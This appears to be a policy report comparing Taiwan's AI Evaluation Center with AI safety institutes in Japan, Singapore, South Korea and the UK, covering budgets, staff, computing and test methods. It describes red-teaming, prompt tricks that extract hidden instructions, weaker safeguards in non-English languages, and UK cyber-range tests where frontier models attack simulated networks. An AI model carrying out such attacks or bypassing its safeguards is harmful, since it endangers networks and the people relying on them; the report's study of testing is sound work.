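The Digital Agency's recent AI spending is for tools that officials will use. The agency's *Launch of Large-Scale Pilot Project of Government AI "GENNAI"* lists seven projects for fiscal 2026, including software to help draft answers to questions in parliament and a large collection of government data. Another is a "verification environment" for government AI, which could give the agency's engineers useful experience of testing, but the aim of the whole program is to get good AI into government offices.

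The job of examining AI safety went to J-AISI instead. Ten ministries and five government-affiliated organizations set it up in February 2024, according to the Japan AI Safety Institute's *Factsheet of AI Safety in Japan 2025* (2026). Its office is in the Information-technology Promotion Agency, a public body under the economy ministry. J-AISI had about 30 staff in late 2025, when the government planned to double that number. Even after doubling, it would have had fewer staff than AISI had in technical roles alone.

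Joint ownership makes J-AISI's resources hard to measure. An expert at one of the five affiliated organizations may spend a month on a J-AISI project without being counted in its headcount, while some of the people who are counted work on guidelines and international meetings. Joint ownership also means that each of the ten ministries can regard funding the institute as another ministry's responsibility.

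South Korea placed its AI safety institute in the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute (ETRI), a large government-funded laboratory. The institute opened in November 2024 and planned to reach about 30 staff during 2025. ETRI employs the staff, so they are not officials of the Ministry of Science and ICT, which enforces the AI Basic Act. The ministry can ask the institute for technical advice when it receives a developer's risk report, but about 30 people would struggle if several developers reported at once.

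Singapore similarly gave the role of safety institute to a university centre in 2024. The government had founded the Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University two years earlier with S$50 million (nearly US$40 million). That sum funded several years of the centre's research on privacy, trustworthy data sharing and other subjects besides AI, so it does not show how much Singapore spends on testing advanced models.

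### The UK institute's money

AISI began in 2023 as a government taskforce with an initial £100 million. By 2025 its budget was about £66 million a year. At current exchange rates, that is about 27 times what Taiwan plans to spend on AI evaluation. The United Kingdom has about three times as many people as Taiwan, so AISI's budget per resident is roughly nine times Taiwan's planned spending.

AISI's money covers tests of dangerous capabilities, research on safeguards and grants to outside scientists, while Taiwan's covers product testing and standards. The gap in spending on frontier AI risk is therefore even wider than the gap between the two sums.

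### Computing power

The Ministry of Digital Affairs' (MODA's) pool of 40 AI processors dates from 2024 and consists of 32 NVIDIA H100s and eight AMD MI300Xs. Software companies can apply to use them for free, according to the ministry's October 2025 report. The pool had supported companies 182 times by July 2025.

The Ministry of Digital Affairs reported that by the end of that year the total was 242, and that 186 companies had developed 266 models and services. Eighty of these companies had turned their work into products, in fields such as medicine, finance and disaster response. The ministry planned to expand the pool to 140 processors and help companies more than 300 times in 2026.

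MODA's 2027 budget sets aside money to keep 140 processors running and raises the target to 450. The money comes from an NT$863 million budget that also covers other projects, including an online marketplace where public bodies buy software. MODA does not list evaluation among its purposes for the processors.

AISI has priority access to the British government's public research computers. The largest is Isambard-AI in Bristol, which has 5,448 NVIDIA GH200 chips, a newer type than the H100. That is 136 times as many chips as MODA's original pool and 39 times as many as the expanded one. AISI does not own the machine and shares it with university researchers, so only some of the chips are available to it at any time.

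The comparison matters less for testing than it would for training. A developer that keeps its model private usually runs it on its own servers, and testers connect over the internet. The testers need computers for the simulated network that the model attacks, but ordinary servers are enough.

By contrast, testers have to run models with downloadable weights on their own hardware. The weights are the numbers a model learns in training. A model with a trillion weights, at one byte each, needs about 1,000 gigabytes of memory, plus some working space. An H100 processor has 80 gigabytes, so a server with eight of them has 640 and cannot hold the model, but two such servers can. A server with eight MI300Xs has 1,536 gigabytes and can hold it alone. MODA's original 40 processors could therefore run about three copies of a model this size at once.

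That is enough for a serious but slow evaluation. Testers often repeat a task many times because a model may fail nine times and succeed on the tenth, and with three copies they would wait much longer for results. They would also have little capacity to retrain a model to check whether its safeguards are easy to remove. Still, a shortage of chips cannot explain why Taiwan has no program to test dangerous capabilities, because MODA could reserve a tenth of its expanded pool for such tests and still leave companies three times as many processors as they had in 2025.

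Japan and South Korea have much larger public computing systems. One of J-AISI's affiliated organizations, the National Institute of Advanced Industrial Science and Technology, runs a supercomputer called ABCI 3.0 with more than 6,000 NVIDIA H200 chips. South Korea's science ministry set out in 2025 to buy about 13,000 advanced processors, mainly so that Korean companies and universities could build their own models. Both governments could give their safety institutes plenty of computing power. The institutes need a guaranteed share, because a tester who has to wait behind other users may not finish before a model is released.

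### Evaluators as a share of ministry staff

One way to compare states of different sizes is to divide the number of evaluators by the staff of the parent ministry. In the United Kingdom, the parent ministry is the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which has around 3,000 core staff, not counting separate agencies such as the Met Office. If AISI has 100 technical staff, the share is about 3%. It would rise only to 4% if the department had 2,500 staff.

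Taiwan's share is harder to estimate because MODA's staffing table divides posts by agency and type of employment and has no category for evaluators, but the budget does allow an upper limit. MODA plans to spend NT$865 million on personnel for 638 posts, an average of NT$1.36 million each. If its contractors spent the entire NT$100 million on people at that average cost, they could employ about 74. That would equal 11.6% of MODA's posts, about three and a half times the British share.

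This does not show that Taiwan takes testing more seriously. The contractors also have to pay for software, offices and travel. If half the money went to salaries, the number would fall to 37 people, or about 6%. None of them would be MODA employees, so the share of MODA's own staff who test models could be close to zero. The share therefore ranges from almost zero to 12%, depending on who counts as staff.

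An institute's share of its ministry's staff also changes when the ministry reorganizes. After the 2024 election, the British department took over the Government Digital Service, which builds the government's websites and online services. This lowered AISI's share of the department's staff, although the institute lost no testers. J-AISI has ten parent ministries, so there is no sensible total to compare its staff with.

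The ratio's main flaw is that it treats all evaluators as equal. Someone who checks whether a chatbot understands Taiwanese idioms counts the same as someone who checks whether it can take over a company's network. The number of people who can design and run a dangerous-capability evaluation would be a better measure. Ten such people could tell a minister more about frontier risk than 74 people who test consumer products.

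### How each body recruits specialists

MODA fills most of its posts through the civil service, which candidates normally enter by national examination. The law also lets it hire up to 100 specialists on contract. For 2027, the ministry itself has budgeted for only 23 contract staff, or 78 including its two administrations. Both figures are below the legal limit, so the limit has not constrained MODA's contract hiring.

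Pay is a more likely obstacle. The digital industries administration has set aside NT$13.9 million for the basic pay of its 21 contract staff, or about NT$663,000 (US$21,000) each per year. Before bonuses, that is less than the average of about NT$899,000 for its permanent civil servants, even though contract hiring can be a way to pay experts more than the normal scale allows. An engineer who can test frontier models could earn several times as much at a Taiwanese chip company. This may be one reason MODA pays outside contractors, which can set their own salaries, to do evaluations.

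MODA has taken recruitment more seriously for cybersecurity. It is working to add a cybersecurity category to the senior civil service examination, and it retrains officials from other fields who want to change careers. The ministry says about 150 of them had moved into cybersecurity work by March 2026. Staff at agencies with important security duties receive a pay supplement, which MODA has extended to more agencies and people.

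The same three measures would suit AI evaluators. MODA has started on training, with NT$52 million in 2027 to build the AI skills of government technology staff, and it planned to issue a guide to AI skills for public servants by the end of 2026. But these courses are mainly for people who will use AI or build services with it. A pay supplement for evaluators would probably help more. Doubling the average pay of 20 contract staff would cost about NT$13 million a year, or 0.1% of MODA's budget.

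Japan's Digital Agency recruits many of its engineers and designers from companies. They often join part-time or on fixed terms and may keep another job, which helps the agency attract people who would not take a full-time civil service post. But they may leave just as they have learned how the government works. Those who also work for a technology supplier may also have a conflict of interest, which would be more serious when judging an AI developer's model than when redesigning a tax form.

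J-AISI relies heavily on secondment, in which employers lend staff to other organizations for a limited time. Its first director, Murakami Akiko, came from the insurer Sompo Japan. Secondment gives a new institute experienced people quickly without creating permanent posts, but the institute then has to train replacements every few years. Frontier testing changes so quickly that losing one good tester can set a small team back by months.

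In South Korea and Singapore, the specialists are employed by the host institutions, ETRI and Nanyang Technological University. Both routinely recruit researchers, and a scientist can join without giving up a research career. They are a good source of people who can design careful experiments, but they are less likely to attract working hackers, who do not usually look for jobs at universities.

AISI combines several of these methods and also pays more. It has advertised technical jobs at £65,000 to £145,000 a year, combining a civil service salary with an allowance for technical skill. The jobs fall outside the government's usual pay framework for digital specialists. Many are for fixed terms of about two years, and AISI also accepts people on loan. The top salary is well below what a leading AI company pays, but high enough for people who believe in the work to accept. AISI's chief scientist,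 Geoffrey Irving, previously worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

### Do digital ministries hire technical staff more easily?

Supporters of digital ministries often argue that engineers would rather work for a new organization run by people who understand technology. Japan's Digital Agency is the best evidence for this. About a third of its staff came from the private sector when it opened. That would be very unusual in an older ministry, where most officials join after university and stay for decades. The agency was new, so it could write its own job descriptions and had no established staff to object to outsiders.

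But the Digital Agency's hires came to build government services, and Japan put J-AISI in a body under the economy ministry, one of the older and more powerful ministries. If a digital ministry's recruiting advantage extended to AI evaluators, the Digital Agency would have been the natural place for them. This is only modest evidence against such an advantage, because ten ministries wanted a share in the institute and the decision may have had more to do with politics than with recruitment.

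Taiwan's experience is less favorable. Contract staff hold 12% of MODA's posts, and the ministry proper spent less on personnel in 2025 than it had planned. Other parts of government can also use MODA's most successful recruiting measure, the package for cybersecurity staff. Even a long-established ministry can offer the pay supplement if it has important systems to protect, so the advantage comes from the pay rule rather than from working at MODA.

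Britain's AISI attracted specialists with a clear mission, early access to important models and salaries that the government had specially approved. It started as a taskforce that reported to the prime minister and the science department, more than a year before that department took over the Government Digital Service. Its pay and contracts didn't require a digital ministry either, and a defense or interior ministry with the same permission could have made the same offers.

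A fair test of the claim would compare how long similar technical jobs with the same pay stay vacant in new and old ministries. Without that comparison, it is plausible for software engineers and designers but has little support for people who test frontier models. These testers are so few, and companies pay them so well, that the terms of the job probably matter more than which ministry offers it. A government that wants to hire them can start by approving higher pay for a few dozen posts, which is much quicker than founding a ministry.

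## What Taiwan's AI Evaluation Center has tested

Taiwan has tested many models given how little it spends on the work. By September 2026 the AI Evaluation Center (AIEC) had compared 188 language models, including ones from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, on how well they handle Taiwan's language, society and values. None of MODA's published test methods checks whether a model can carry out a cyberattack, help somebody make a biological weapon or escape human control.

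### How the center began

MODA launched AIEC at a university in Taipei on December 6, 2023. According to Taipei Tech's *2023 Ministry of Digital Affairs launches AI product and system evaluation center* (2023), the guests included Meta, Microsoft and the developers of TAIDE, a Taiwanese language model backed by the government's research council. Audrey Tang, then the digital minister, said MODA would address the risks of AI products as well as promote them. Guided by international standards, the ministry had already chosen ten qualities to test: safety, explainability, resilience, fairness, accuracy, transparency, accountability, reliability, privacy and security.

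AIEC itself consists only of a committee that sets policy and a group that reviews technical questions, according to *人工智慧(AI)產品與系統評測參考指引(草案)* (2024), a draft testing guide from MODA's digital industries administration (數位發展部數位產業署). Two outside bodies do the practical work: the Industrial Technology Research Institute, a large government-backed laboratory, and the National Institute of Cyber Security. AIEC therefore had access to cybersecurity experts from the start.

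In the spring of 2024, Tang invited Meta, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI to join a pilot. According to the Ministry of Digital Affairs' transcript, *Meeting with international AI companies on information integrity alignment assembly*, Tang presented AIEC first, though most of the meeting was about deceptive AI content online. Companies that joined would get regular reports on whether each new version of their model had improved or got worse on Taiwanese questions. In return, Tang wanted a connection to the model, if possible through some developers' pre-release evaluation programs. For models with downloadable weights, Tang told the companies, "we don't actually need your permission", though an agreement would be better.

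Max Chen of Meta asked whether AIEC would write its own standards or work with other countries. Tang replied that accuracy was the only quality on the list missing from the risk framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Tang then moved on to deceptive content before any of the four companies had agreed to take part.

TAIDE was the first model in the pilot, and Tang encouraged other developers to take part. All the companies that MODA has since named as submitting models are Taiwanese. MODA's October 2025 report to the legislature lists the chip designer MediaTek, the cloud company TWSC, Foxconn's research institute and Chang Chun Petrochemical. Others, including the AI companies Yating and APMIC, described their experience at a MODA press conference in September 2026 (邱, 2026, *讓你的AI懂臺灣！數位發展部公布臺灣主權AI評測結果，攜手產官打造可信任AI生態系*). A foreign developer may have submitted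 a model without publicity, but MODA would have had good reason to announce it.

### How a test works

The 2024 guide is voluntary and covers AI products in the industries that MODA oversees. It describes an automated test for language models:

1. The developer connects the model to AIEC's testing tool through an API, an interface that lets one program send requests to another.
2. The developer also supplies the model's settings, such as the maximum length of an answer and how much randomness goes into its choice of words.
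3. A tester selects the qualities to test, the product's risk level and its field of use.
4. The tool sends the questions, collects the answers and checks them against the expected ones.
5. The tester reads the results on screen.

The guide gives test procedures for only five of the ten qualities.

| Quality | What the tester does | What counts against the model |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Has the model produce text in Chinese | Words that people in Taiwan do not use |
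| Reliability | Asks for the keywords of a short text, or for a translation of a sentence with wrong or misplaced characters | Missing or incorrect keywords |
| Security | Sends instructions meant to trick the model | Revealing its hidden instructions or breaking its rules |
| Privacy | Tries to draw out personal data | Anything that looks like an identity, phone or credit card number |
| Fairness | Changes a trait in a question, such as age, religion or nationality | An answer that changes with the trait |

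Tang gave the four companies an example of an accuracy item, in which the tool asks the model to translate "please give me some potato" into Taiwanese Mandarin. A good answer is 請給我一些馬鈴薯. A model that uses 土豆 for potato fails the item, because that is the mainland Chinese word, and in Taiwan it usually means peanuts. The answer key also has to include 洋芋, another common Taiwanese word for potato.

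Some of the other checks are crude. The fairness test treats any change in the answer as a sign of bias, but a pregnant woman who asks about a medicine may need different advice from other patients. The privacy test can flag an invented phone number as readily as a real one. Under the guide, people can help check the answers to both tests, which should catch some of these mistakes.

AIEC has since added school exams. In October 2025 MODA reported that the center was testing open models with questions from the national junior high school exam. MODA's April 2026 report instead mentions the General Scholastic Ability Test, which students take to enter university, and questions on "Taiwan values". By September the center was using Chinese and social studies questions from the last five years of that test. The center may have changed exams because the leading models were all scoring close to 100%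 on the junior high questions, which would make it impossible to rank them. Scores from before and after the change are not comparable.

University entrance questions are a sensible choice because specialists wrote them and most are multiple choice, so a program can mark a model's answers against the official key. But the questions and answers are public, and developers may have trained their models on them, deliberately or not, in which case a high score can partly reflect memorization. Tang's plan for the translation items would have reduced this problem by giving developers a sample and keeping the rest secret.

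The values questions are harder for outsiders to judge. MODA's September press release says they are based on matters on which Taiwanese society has a degree of consensus, but it includes no sample question and does not explain how AIEC identified that consensus.

In 2024 MODA texted a survey on AI and online information to 200,000 people. It then selected a representative sample, and more than 450 people discussed the subject online in groups of about ten. Tang said such assemblies would help define the qualities that need the public's judgment, and an earlier round had produced principles for training TAIDE. A values test that drew on these assemblies would be easier to defend than one officials wrote on their own.

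Limiting the test to points of consensus makes it fairer, but also means it can't detect a model's bias on subjects that divide Taiwanese voters, such as how close relations with China should be.

Companies advertise their results. In October 2025 mashdigi's *APMIC ACE-1-24B passed the AIEC trustworthy test certification* described APMIC's model as one of the first trustworthy traditional Chinese models in Taiwan. The 2024 guide does not set a minimum score, so it is unclear how hard it is to pass. A buyer can reasonably take a pass to mean that the testers found the model acceptable on the qualities they checked, using the developer's settings, but a later version might do worse. A pass is not a license, because no Taiwanese law requires a model to have one.

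### What the totals include

MODA has given several totals for AIEC's work, and they do not all count the same things.

| Date | Total | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | 90 | Products and models that companies submitted |
| December 2025 | 77 | Open language models connected with large foreign companies, which AIEC tested on its own initiative |
| Target for 2026 | 145 | Open language models, Taiwanese and foreign |
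| July 2026 | 163 | Large language models from around the world |
| September 2026 | 188 | Taiwanese and foreign models, at least one of them closed |

The 90 submissions include finished products, so some of them may not be language models. AIEC could test the 77 open models without help from their developers. The target of 145 was cumulative, so AIEC needed only 68 more during 2026, and it could count Taiwanese models toward the target.

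Lin Yi-jing gave the figure 163 in a speech on July 29, according to 中央社's *林宜敬：AIEC以台灣觀點評測模型 主權AI可創造商機* (2026). If all 163 were open models, AIEC had exceeded its target five months early. But Lin spoke of large language models in general, so the figure may include closed models and models companies submitted. It cannot include everything AIEC had tested, because the two totals from December add up to 167.

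The total then rose by 25 in about five weeks. That pace is possible because the tool is automated and can run the same questions on any number of models once connected to them. Developers also tend to release a model in several sizes, and AIEC may count each size separately. The totals are good evidence that the center works steadily, but comparing them with those of an institute that spends weeks on a single model would be misleading.

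### How the leading foreign models did

OpenAI came first in the September ranking, Anthropic second, Google third and Yating's model fourth, according to 吳 (2026), *數發部台灣主權AI評測出爐 本土模型「雅婷智慧」奪第4*, a report for Taiwan's public broadcaster. AIEC published an earlier round on May 6. In that round, APMIC's ACE-1 was in the top five overall and first on Taiwan values, according to the company's own announcement, which Wang reported in *APMIC's Traditional Chinese model ACE-1 ranks in global top 5*.

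These results weaken the argument that Taiwan needs local models because they know Taiwan better. Three American companies, which build their models for customers worldwide, did better on a test about Taiwan than any local company. Part of the reason may be that exam questions in Chinese and social studies depend on careful reading and reasoning, which the strongest general models do well. ACE-1 came first on values, which suggests that local training helps more there.

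A rank also doesn't show how far apart the models scored. If the leading models answered nearly every question correctly, a few questions could separate first place from fourth. A Taiwanese hospital or bank that wants to keep its data in the country would then lose little accuracy by choosing Yating.

### The case for testing local knowledge

Lin mainly argues that a model usually takes on the outlook of the country that trained it. He said in September that a model can write perfect traditional Chinese and still apply another country's laws or political assumptions. That can do practical harm if, for example, someone in Taipei asks about a rent dispute and gets an answer based on mainland Chinese law, written in traditional characters that make it look local.

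Political bias is also a problem in models made outside China. Researchers have found that OpenAI's GPT models gave more pro-China answers on subjects such as the US-China trade war when asked in Chinese than in English. An American or European test in English would miss this. AIEC tests models in the language Taiwanese users write in, which is a good reason for Taiwan to do its own testing.

Taiwan also can't rely on its own model, TAIDE. Work on it appeared to have stalled by spring 2025, according to industry sources in Taiwan Business TOPICS's *Driving AI Sovereignty in the Face of DeepSeek Rivalry* (2025). Much of TAIDE's training data came from government documents, which limited what it could do. If Taiwanese offices and companies mostly use models that others built, they need to know how those models differ.

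AIEC's results save time and money for small software companies that can't afford to compare 188 models themselves. According to Taiwan News, the center plans to help buyers in particular fields by testing models for law and finance. Other ministries are to supply the regulations and professional knowledge for these tests. MODA brought 28 government bodies together in April 2025 to share its experience, and AIEC offers to help them set up their own tests.

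Lin also hopes to sell Taiwan's experience abroad, as part of packages for countries that want sovereign AI. That gives MODA a commercial interest in Taiwanese companies ranking well. The September results put three American companies at the top, which is some evidence that the ranking wasn't rigged.

Taiwan's test scores models on their values, but it is voluntary and has no legal consequences, so a developer can ignore it. In China, by contrast, the rules for public AI services require content to reflect "core socialist values". Some people will object to a government center scoring models on their values at all, and the objection would be strong if a low score kept a model off the market. The objection could also become more serious if public bodies started to require a minimum values score from their suppliers.

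### Cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control

AIEC has tested at least one closed model from a frontier developer. Anthropic doesn't release its models' weights, so AIEC must have used one through an online service. OpenAI and Google have released both open and closed models, and their places in the ranking don't show which kind AIEC tested. Ordinary customers can buy access to all three companies' closed models, so AIEC would not have needed a special agreement.

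There is no sign that AIEC has had pre-release access to a foreign frontier model. Tang asked for it in 2024, but when MODA described the center's work to the legislature in October 2025 and April 2026, it did not mention any such arrangement. Taiwanese companies may have submitted products before selling them, which would be useful to the companies but would not give the government early warning about the most capable models.

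Several of AIEC's ten qualities cover fewer severe risks than their names might suggest. In the 2024 guide, "security" covers attacks on a model, so a model that resists all of them could still be very good at hacking. "Safety" covers product malfunctions, for example in a factory or on the road. None of the guide's procedures involves biology.

The guide comes closest to addressing loss of control when it warns about AI systems that depart from human norms of behavior, by which it mainly means systems whose output starts to differ from what people expect. It advises companies to watch for such changes and to shut down systems whose risks exceed what they will accept. This is good advice, but it does not come with a test.

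The guide's four risk levels, which follow a draft of the European Union's AI Act, depend on what a product is for. The guide recommends testing high-risk products, such as software that screens job applicants. It classes chatbots as limited-risk and lets their developers decide whether to test them. So even the most powerful model would be a low priority for testing if a company offered it as a chatbot.

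This choice was understandable in March 2024, because no model could yet complete a long cyberattack by itself. It is much harder to defend in late 2026. AIEC may have done sensitive tests in secret, but MODA's 2027 budget mentions no such work.

The best defense of AIEC is that other countries already do these tests. A model that can break into a company's network in a British test can do the same in Taiwan, so there is little point in repeating the whole test in Taipei. Nobody else is likely to check whether a model understands Taiwanese society, so it makes sense for a center with a small budget to focus on that.

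This is a good argument for not copying a foreign institute, but it doesn't justify leaving out severe risks. Taiwan has no right to see another government's unpublished results, and what that government publishes may come too late or leave out details that defenders need. Some severe risks also depend on language. Models may refuse dangerous requests less reliably in Taiwanese Mandarin, Hokkien or Hakka if their developers trained them to refuse mostly in English. AIEC could test this with its existing tool if it had specialists to write the requests and judge how dangerous the answers were. This modest project would suit the center better than almost any other test of severe risk.

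### Partners in France and the United States

Foreign partners could supply some of the missing expertise, but most of AIEC's joint work so far has been on languages and product standards. Its link with NIST dates from Tang's time as minister. Tang visited NIST's director and received a return visit, and told the four companies in 2024 that AIEC already had a working relationship with the AI safety institute inside NIST. Tang expected AIEC's tests to meet the standards of the American and British institutes by 2025.

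That was a promising start, because both institutes were interested in dangerous capabilities. Two years later, in April 2026, a MODA report listed NIST among the foreign bodies whose testing systems AIEC wants to connect with, so that Taiwanese companies can meet international requirements. The report doesn't describe a joint test or an exchange of results on frontier models.

AIEC and LNE, France's national testing laboratory, have studied how well AI models understand dialects and proverbs, and they plan to publish their findings together. Proverbs are a good test of language because their meaning often can't be worked out from the separate words. Experience with dialects would help AIEC check whether a model's safeguards work outside standard Mandarin.

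UL Solutions has an AI verification program called UL 3115. AIEC planned to help introduce it in Taiwan in 2026 and try out its procedures there. This could save Taiwanese manufacturers from arranging separate tests abroad for their exports. For help with frontier models, AIEC would do better to build on its contacts at NIST.

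## What the safety institutes of Japan, Singapore, South Korea and the United Kingdom have tested

Taiwan's AIEC leaves dangerous-capability testing to other countries. Of the four countries compared with Taiwan here, only the United Kingdom does much of this testing in public. Its AISI has tested named frontier models for hacking ability, help with biology and behavior that could lead to loss of control. The institutes in Japan, Singapore and South Korea have mostly written guides, built testing tools and joined international exercises.

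| Institute | Legal home | Link to the digital or science minister | Main published work |
|---|---|---|---|
| J-AISI, Japan | A public body under the economy ministry | The Digital Agency is one of 13 government bodies that guide it | Guides, a free testing tool, joint exercises |
| AI Safety Institute, Singapore | Nanyang Technological University | An agency of the digital ministry helps to fund it | Leadership of joint exercises on languages and AI agents |
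| AI Safety Institute, South Korea | A government-funded research laboratory | The science ministry oversees the laboratory | A safety test of a Korean model, joint exercises |
| AISI, United Kingdom | The science department itself | Its staff work for the minister's own department | Tests of frontier models for severe risks |

The institute closest to a minister has tested the most, but it also has far more staff than the others, so its position in government may not be the reason.

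### Japan's guides and tools

The Cabinet Office coordinates the work of the Japan AI Safety Institute (J-AISI) with 12 other ministries and agencies, including the Digital Agency, according to the institute's *National Status Report on AI Safety in Japan 2025* (2026). These bodies discuss policy in a liaison conference and a steering committee and give the institute directives, so the Digital Agency is one of 13 bodies that direct its work.

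It is unclear whether the agency also contributes staff or money, because the status report does not break these down by ministry. J-AISI is so small that no ministry can have sent many people.

J-AISI acknowledges drawbacks to this arrangement. It calls itself a "virtual organization" whose partners have different rules for handling information, and says its layers of governance make it hard to respond quickly. Both problems would matter a great deal in frontier testing, because a developer may offer a model only shortly before release and will want to know exactly who can see the model and the results.

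Most of J-AISI's work so far helps companies test their own AI products. Its guide to evaluation covers ten subjects, including harmful output, false information, fairness, privacy and security. A second guide covers red teaming, which means attacking a system to find its faults. It explains how to plan the exercise, carry out the attacks, and report and fix the faults. In March 2025 J-AISI updated the evaluation guide with material on systems that handle images or sound as well as text, and the red-teaming guide with detailed procedures from a trial on a prototype AI system.

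Turning the guides into test questions still took expertise that many companies lacked. So in September 2025 J-AISI released a free testing tool with its own question sets and source code, which companies can adapt to their products. The following month it formed a task force with about ten companies to improve the tool. The task force's aims are partly commercial. AISI Japan's *AI Safety Evaluation Environment Task Force Study Report (FY2025 Edition) Summary* (2026) lists damage to the reputation of AI developers and providers alongside harm to users and society.

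J-AISI is also building JAI-Trust, a set of safety and security benchmarks for Japanese generative AI. The institute's director, Murakami Akiko, described the project in slides from May 2026, 村上 (2026), *JAI-Trust*. According to the slides, the institute's role includes deterring AI-related events that threaten national security, such as harm to people's lives and property. This mandate is broad enough to cover frontier AI risk.

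Its testing still falls short of that mandate. The status report names no frontier model that J-AISI has tested by itself. In March 2026 the institute still planned to "start building" an environment for third-party evaluation, which it would later use to study the misuse of frontier AI. As of that spring, Japan had a testing method for companies but had not published a test of a leading model. The institute may have started building the environment since then, or done confidential work.

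J-AISI signed a memorandum of cooperation with one frontier developer, Anthropic, on October 29, 2025. J-AISI describes the aim as a trusted AI ecosystem and does not mention pre-release access. A memorandum like this can lead to access later, since the two sides get to know each other, but it does not oblige Anthropic to provide a model.

Anthropic's Claude Mythos, a model with strong hacking abilities, prompted the Japanese government to do more about AI risk. In June 2026, six months after adopting its national AI plan, the government published a draft revision that called for closer cooperation with foreign agencies and AI developers. Japan Herald's *Japan to enhance global cooperation on AI risks* reports that the drafters had models such as Mythos in mind. Japan also decided to ask American AI companies for early data on software vulnerabilities, according to iTnews' *Japan to seek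 early access to software vulnerability data*. This data would help Japan fix its software sooner, but it would include only the vulnerabilities that the companies' models had found and that the companies chose to share. Japan would not learn from it what else the models could do.

J-AISI's choices are defensible because Japanese companies build thousands of products on foreign models, and many failures come from the product rather than the underlying model. A hospital that connects a chatbot to patient records needs to check whether the chatbot leaks them, and testing the underlying model in London can't show that. But J-AISI's guides and tools rely on companies to do the testing, and a Japanese company that buys access to a frontier model usually can't test it with the developer's safeguards off.

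According to the status report, J-AISI also plans to provide technical support for the government's investigations of AI misuse under Article 16 of the AI law, which could bring the institute closer to enforcement. The report's examples are deepfakes and copyright infringement, so the first investigations may have little to do with severe risks.

### Singapore's university institute and its digital ministry

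The Infocomm Media Development Authority, which is under Singapore's digital ministry, helped found and fund the Digital Trust Centre, which became the country's safety institute in May 2024. Singapore's digital minister therefore has more influence over the institute than Japan's digital minister has over J-AISI, though the Singapore institute's researchers work for a university.

The agency also runs tests itself. In late 2024 it held a red teaming challenge with Humane Intelligence, an American nonprofit. Participants from nine Asian countries tried to get biased answers from four models: Anthropic's Claude, Meta's Llama, Cohere's Aya and SEA-LION, a Southeast Asian model developed in Singapore. The models gave biased answers more often when participants wrote in their own languages than when they wrote in English.

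Part of a digital ministry has organized a published test of a leading developer's model, but the test was for cultural bias, which is closer to AIEC's work than to AISI's. Singapore has repeated the challenge, and J-AISI brought Japanese security companies to the January 2026 session to learn red teaming.

In 2025 the same agency and its AI Verify Foundation paired 17 organizations that use AI with 16 specialist testing firms. The firms tested complete applications, such as a hospital's tool for summarizing records. This gave Singapore private testers who could later work on frontier models, though they would need very different skills to judge a cyberattack.

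Singapore's institute does not appear to have published a dangerous-capability evaluation of a frontier model on its own. Its most important tests are the international ones it has led.

### South Korea's institute and the science ministry

South Korea's institute, which is part of ETRI, has a legal basis in Article 12 of the AI Basic Act, which allows the science minister to operate a body for AI safety research. The act gives the institute research tasks but no enforcement powers. No comparable clause exists for the other three institutes.

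The institute's best-known domestic test was of Kanana Essence 1.5, a language model from the Korean internet company Kakao. The institute ran the test with the Telecommunications Technology Association, a standards and testing body, using questions about ordinary harms and high-risk subjects such as weapons. In the results, which the science ministry announced in December 2025, Kakao's model did better on safety than older open models of similar size from Meta and Mistral.

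This test addressed severe risks more directly than anything AIEC has published, because its questions covered weapons. But Kanana was a small model, well behind the frontier. A model that knows little about weapons can score well without strong safeguards, so the result doesn't show how a more capable model would behave. Kakao also cooperated willingly with its own government, so the test doesn't show how the institute could get an unreleased model from a company in California.

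The South Korean and Japanese institutes have begun to share methods. They held their first joint technical workshop on October 8 and 9, 2026, with 30 researchers and engineers, according to *日韓のAI安全機関が初の合同技術会合 2日間で30人、韓国側はマルチモーダル・レッドチーミングを紹介* (春夏冬, 2026). The Korean side presented its work on model evaluation and on red teaming of systems that combine text with other media. Cooperation makes sense for two small institutes because neither can afford specialists in every field.

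### The joint testing exercises

The four institutes also test models together through an international network that first met in November 2024. For that meeting, the American, British and Singaporean institutes ran a pilot test on Llama 3.1 405B, then Meta's largest open model. Japan, South Korea and several other members joined two larger exercises in 2025.

The first of these asked whether a model's safeguards work equally well in different languages. Singapore led it, and the teams covered ten languages, including Japanese, Korean, Malay and Mandarin. They went through four steps:

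1. They translated more than 6,000 test prompts on subjects such as violent crime, privacy and attempts to get around a model's rules.
2. They gave the prompts to two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Google's Gemma 2.
3. Another AI model judged whether each answer was acceptable.
4. People who knew the language checked the judgments.

The safeguards varied by language and type of harm. The AI judge and human reviewers disagreed often enough that the teams advised against relying on the judge alone. In automated tests across many languages, a model may seem safer in one language only because the AI judge is less accurate in that language.

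The next exercise, whose results came out in July 2025, tested AI agents, which are systems that use tools and carry out tasks in several steps. Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and the UK led the work on cyberattacks. According to the AI Security Institute's *Updates on AISI's work*, the purpose was to improve methods for testing agents. The teams used public benchmarks and focused more on whether their tests worked than on how the models scored. For example, an agent can fail because a tool in the test breaks, and a tester who reads only the score would wrongly conclude that the agent lacked the ability.

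These exercises are useful training. An institute with no cyber range can learn from the UK institute how to run a cyber evaluation, and the UK institute gets access to Korean and Japanese speakers. But the exercises provide little evidence about frontier risk, because the language exercise used models that anyone could download and the agent exercise was mainly about method. They also take months to organize, so a new frontier model may be on sale before nine governments have agreed on the questions.

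The network has since focused more on the science of measurement. In December 2025 the members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. In February 2026 they agreed in a paper that every evaluation should have a clear purpose, according to the Japan AI Safety Institute. They met again in Seoul in July. The members have not set up a common procedure for testing new models before release, and any such procedure would need the developers' agreement.

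### British tests of hacking ability

AISI is part of the science department, so its staff are much closer to ministers than university or laboratory researchers would be. No statute created it, and a minister could reorganize it without asking parliament. AISI reported that it studied more than 30 frontier systems in its first two years.

It runs two types of cyber test. In the first, a model gets separate hacking problems. On the hardest set, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had an average success rate of 71.4%, against 68.6% for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, Digital Today reported. GPT-5.5 took under 11 minutes to finish one task that could take a human expert about 12 hours. The second type is the cyber range, in which a model attacks a simulated network.

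AISI published the range results in the table over eight months.

| Published in 2026 | Model | Simulated network | Complete successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | Claude Mythos Preview | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| May | Newer version of Mythos Preview | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 |
| May | Newer version of Mythos Preview | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 |
| December | GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | None |
| December | GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 completed runs |
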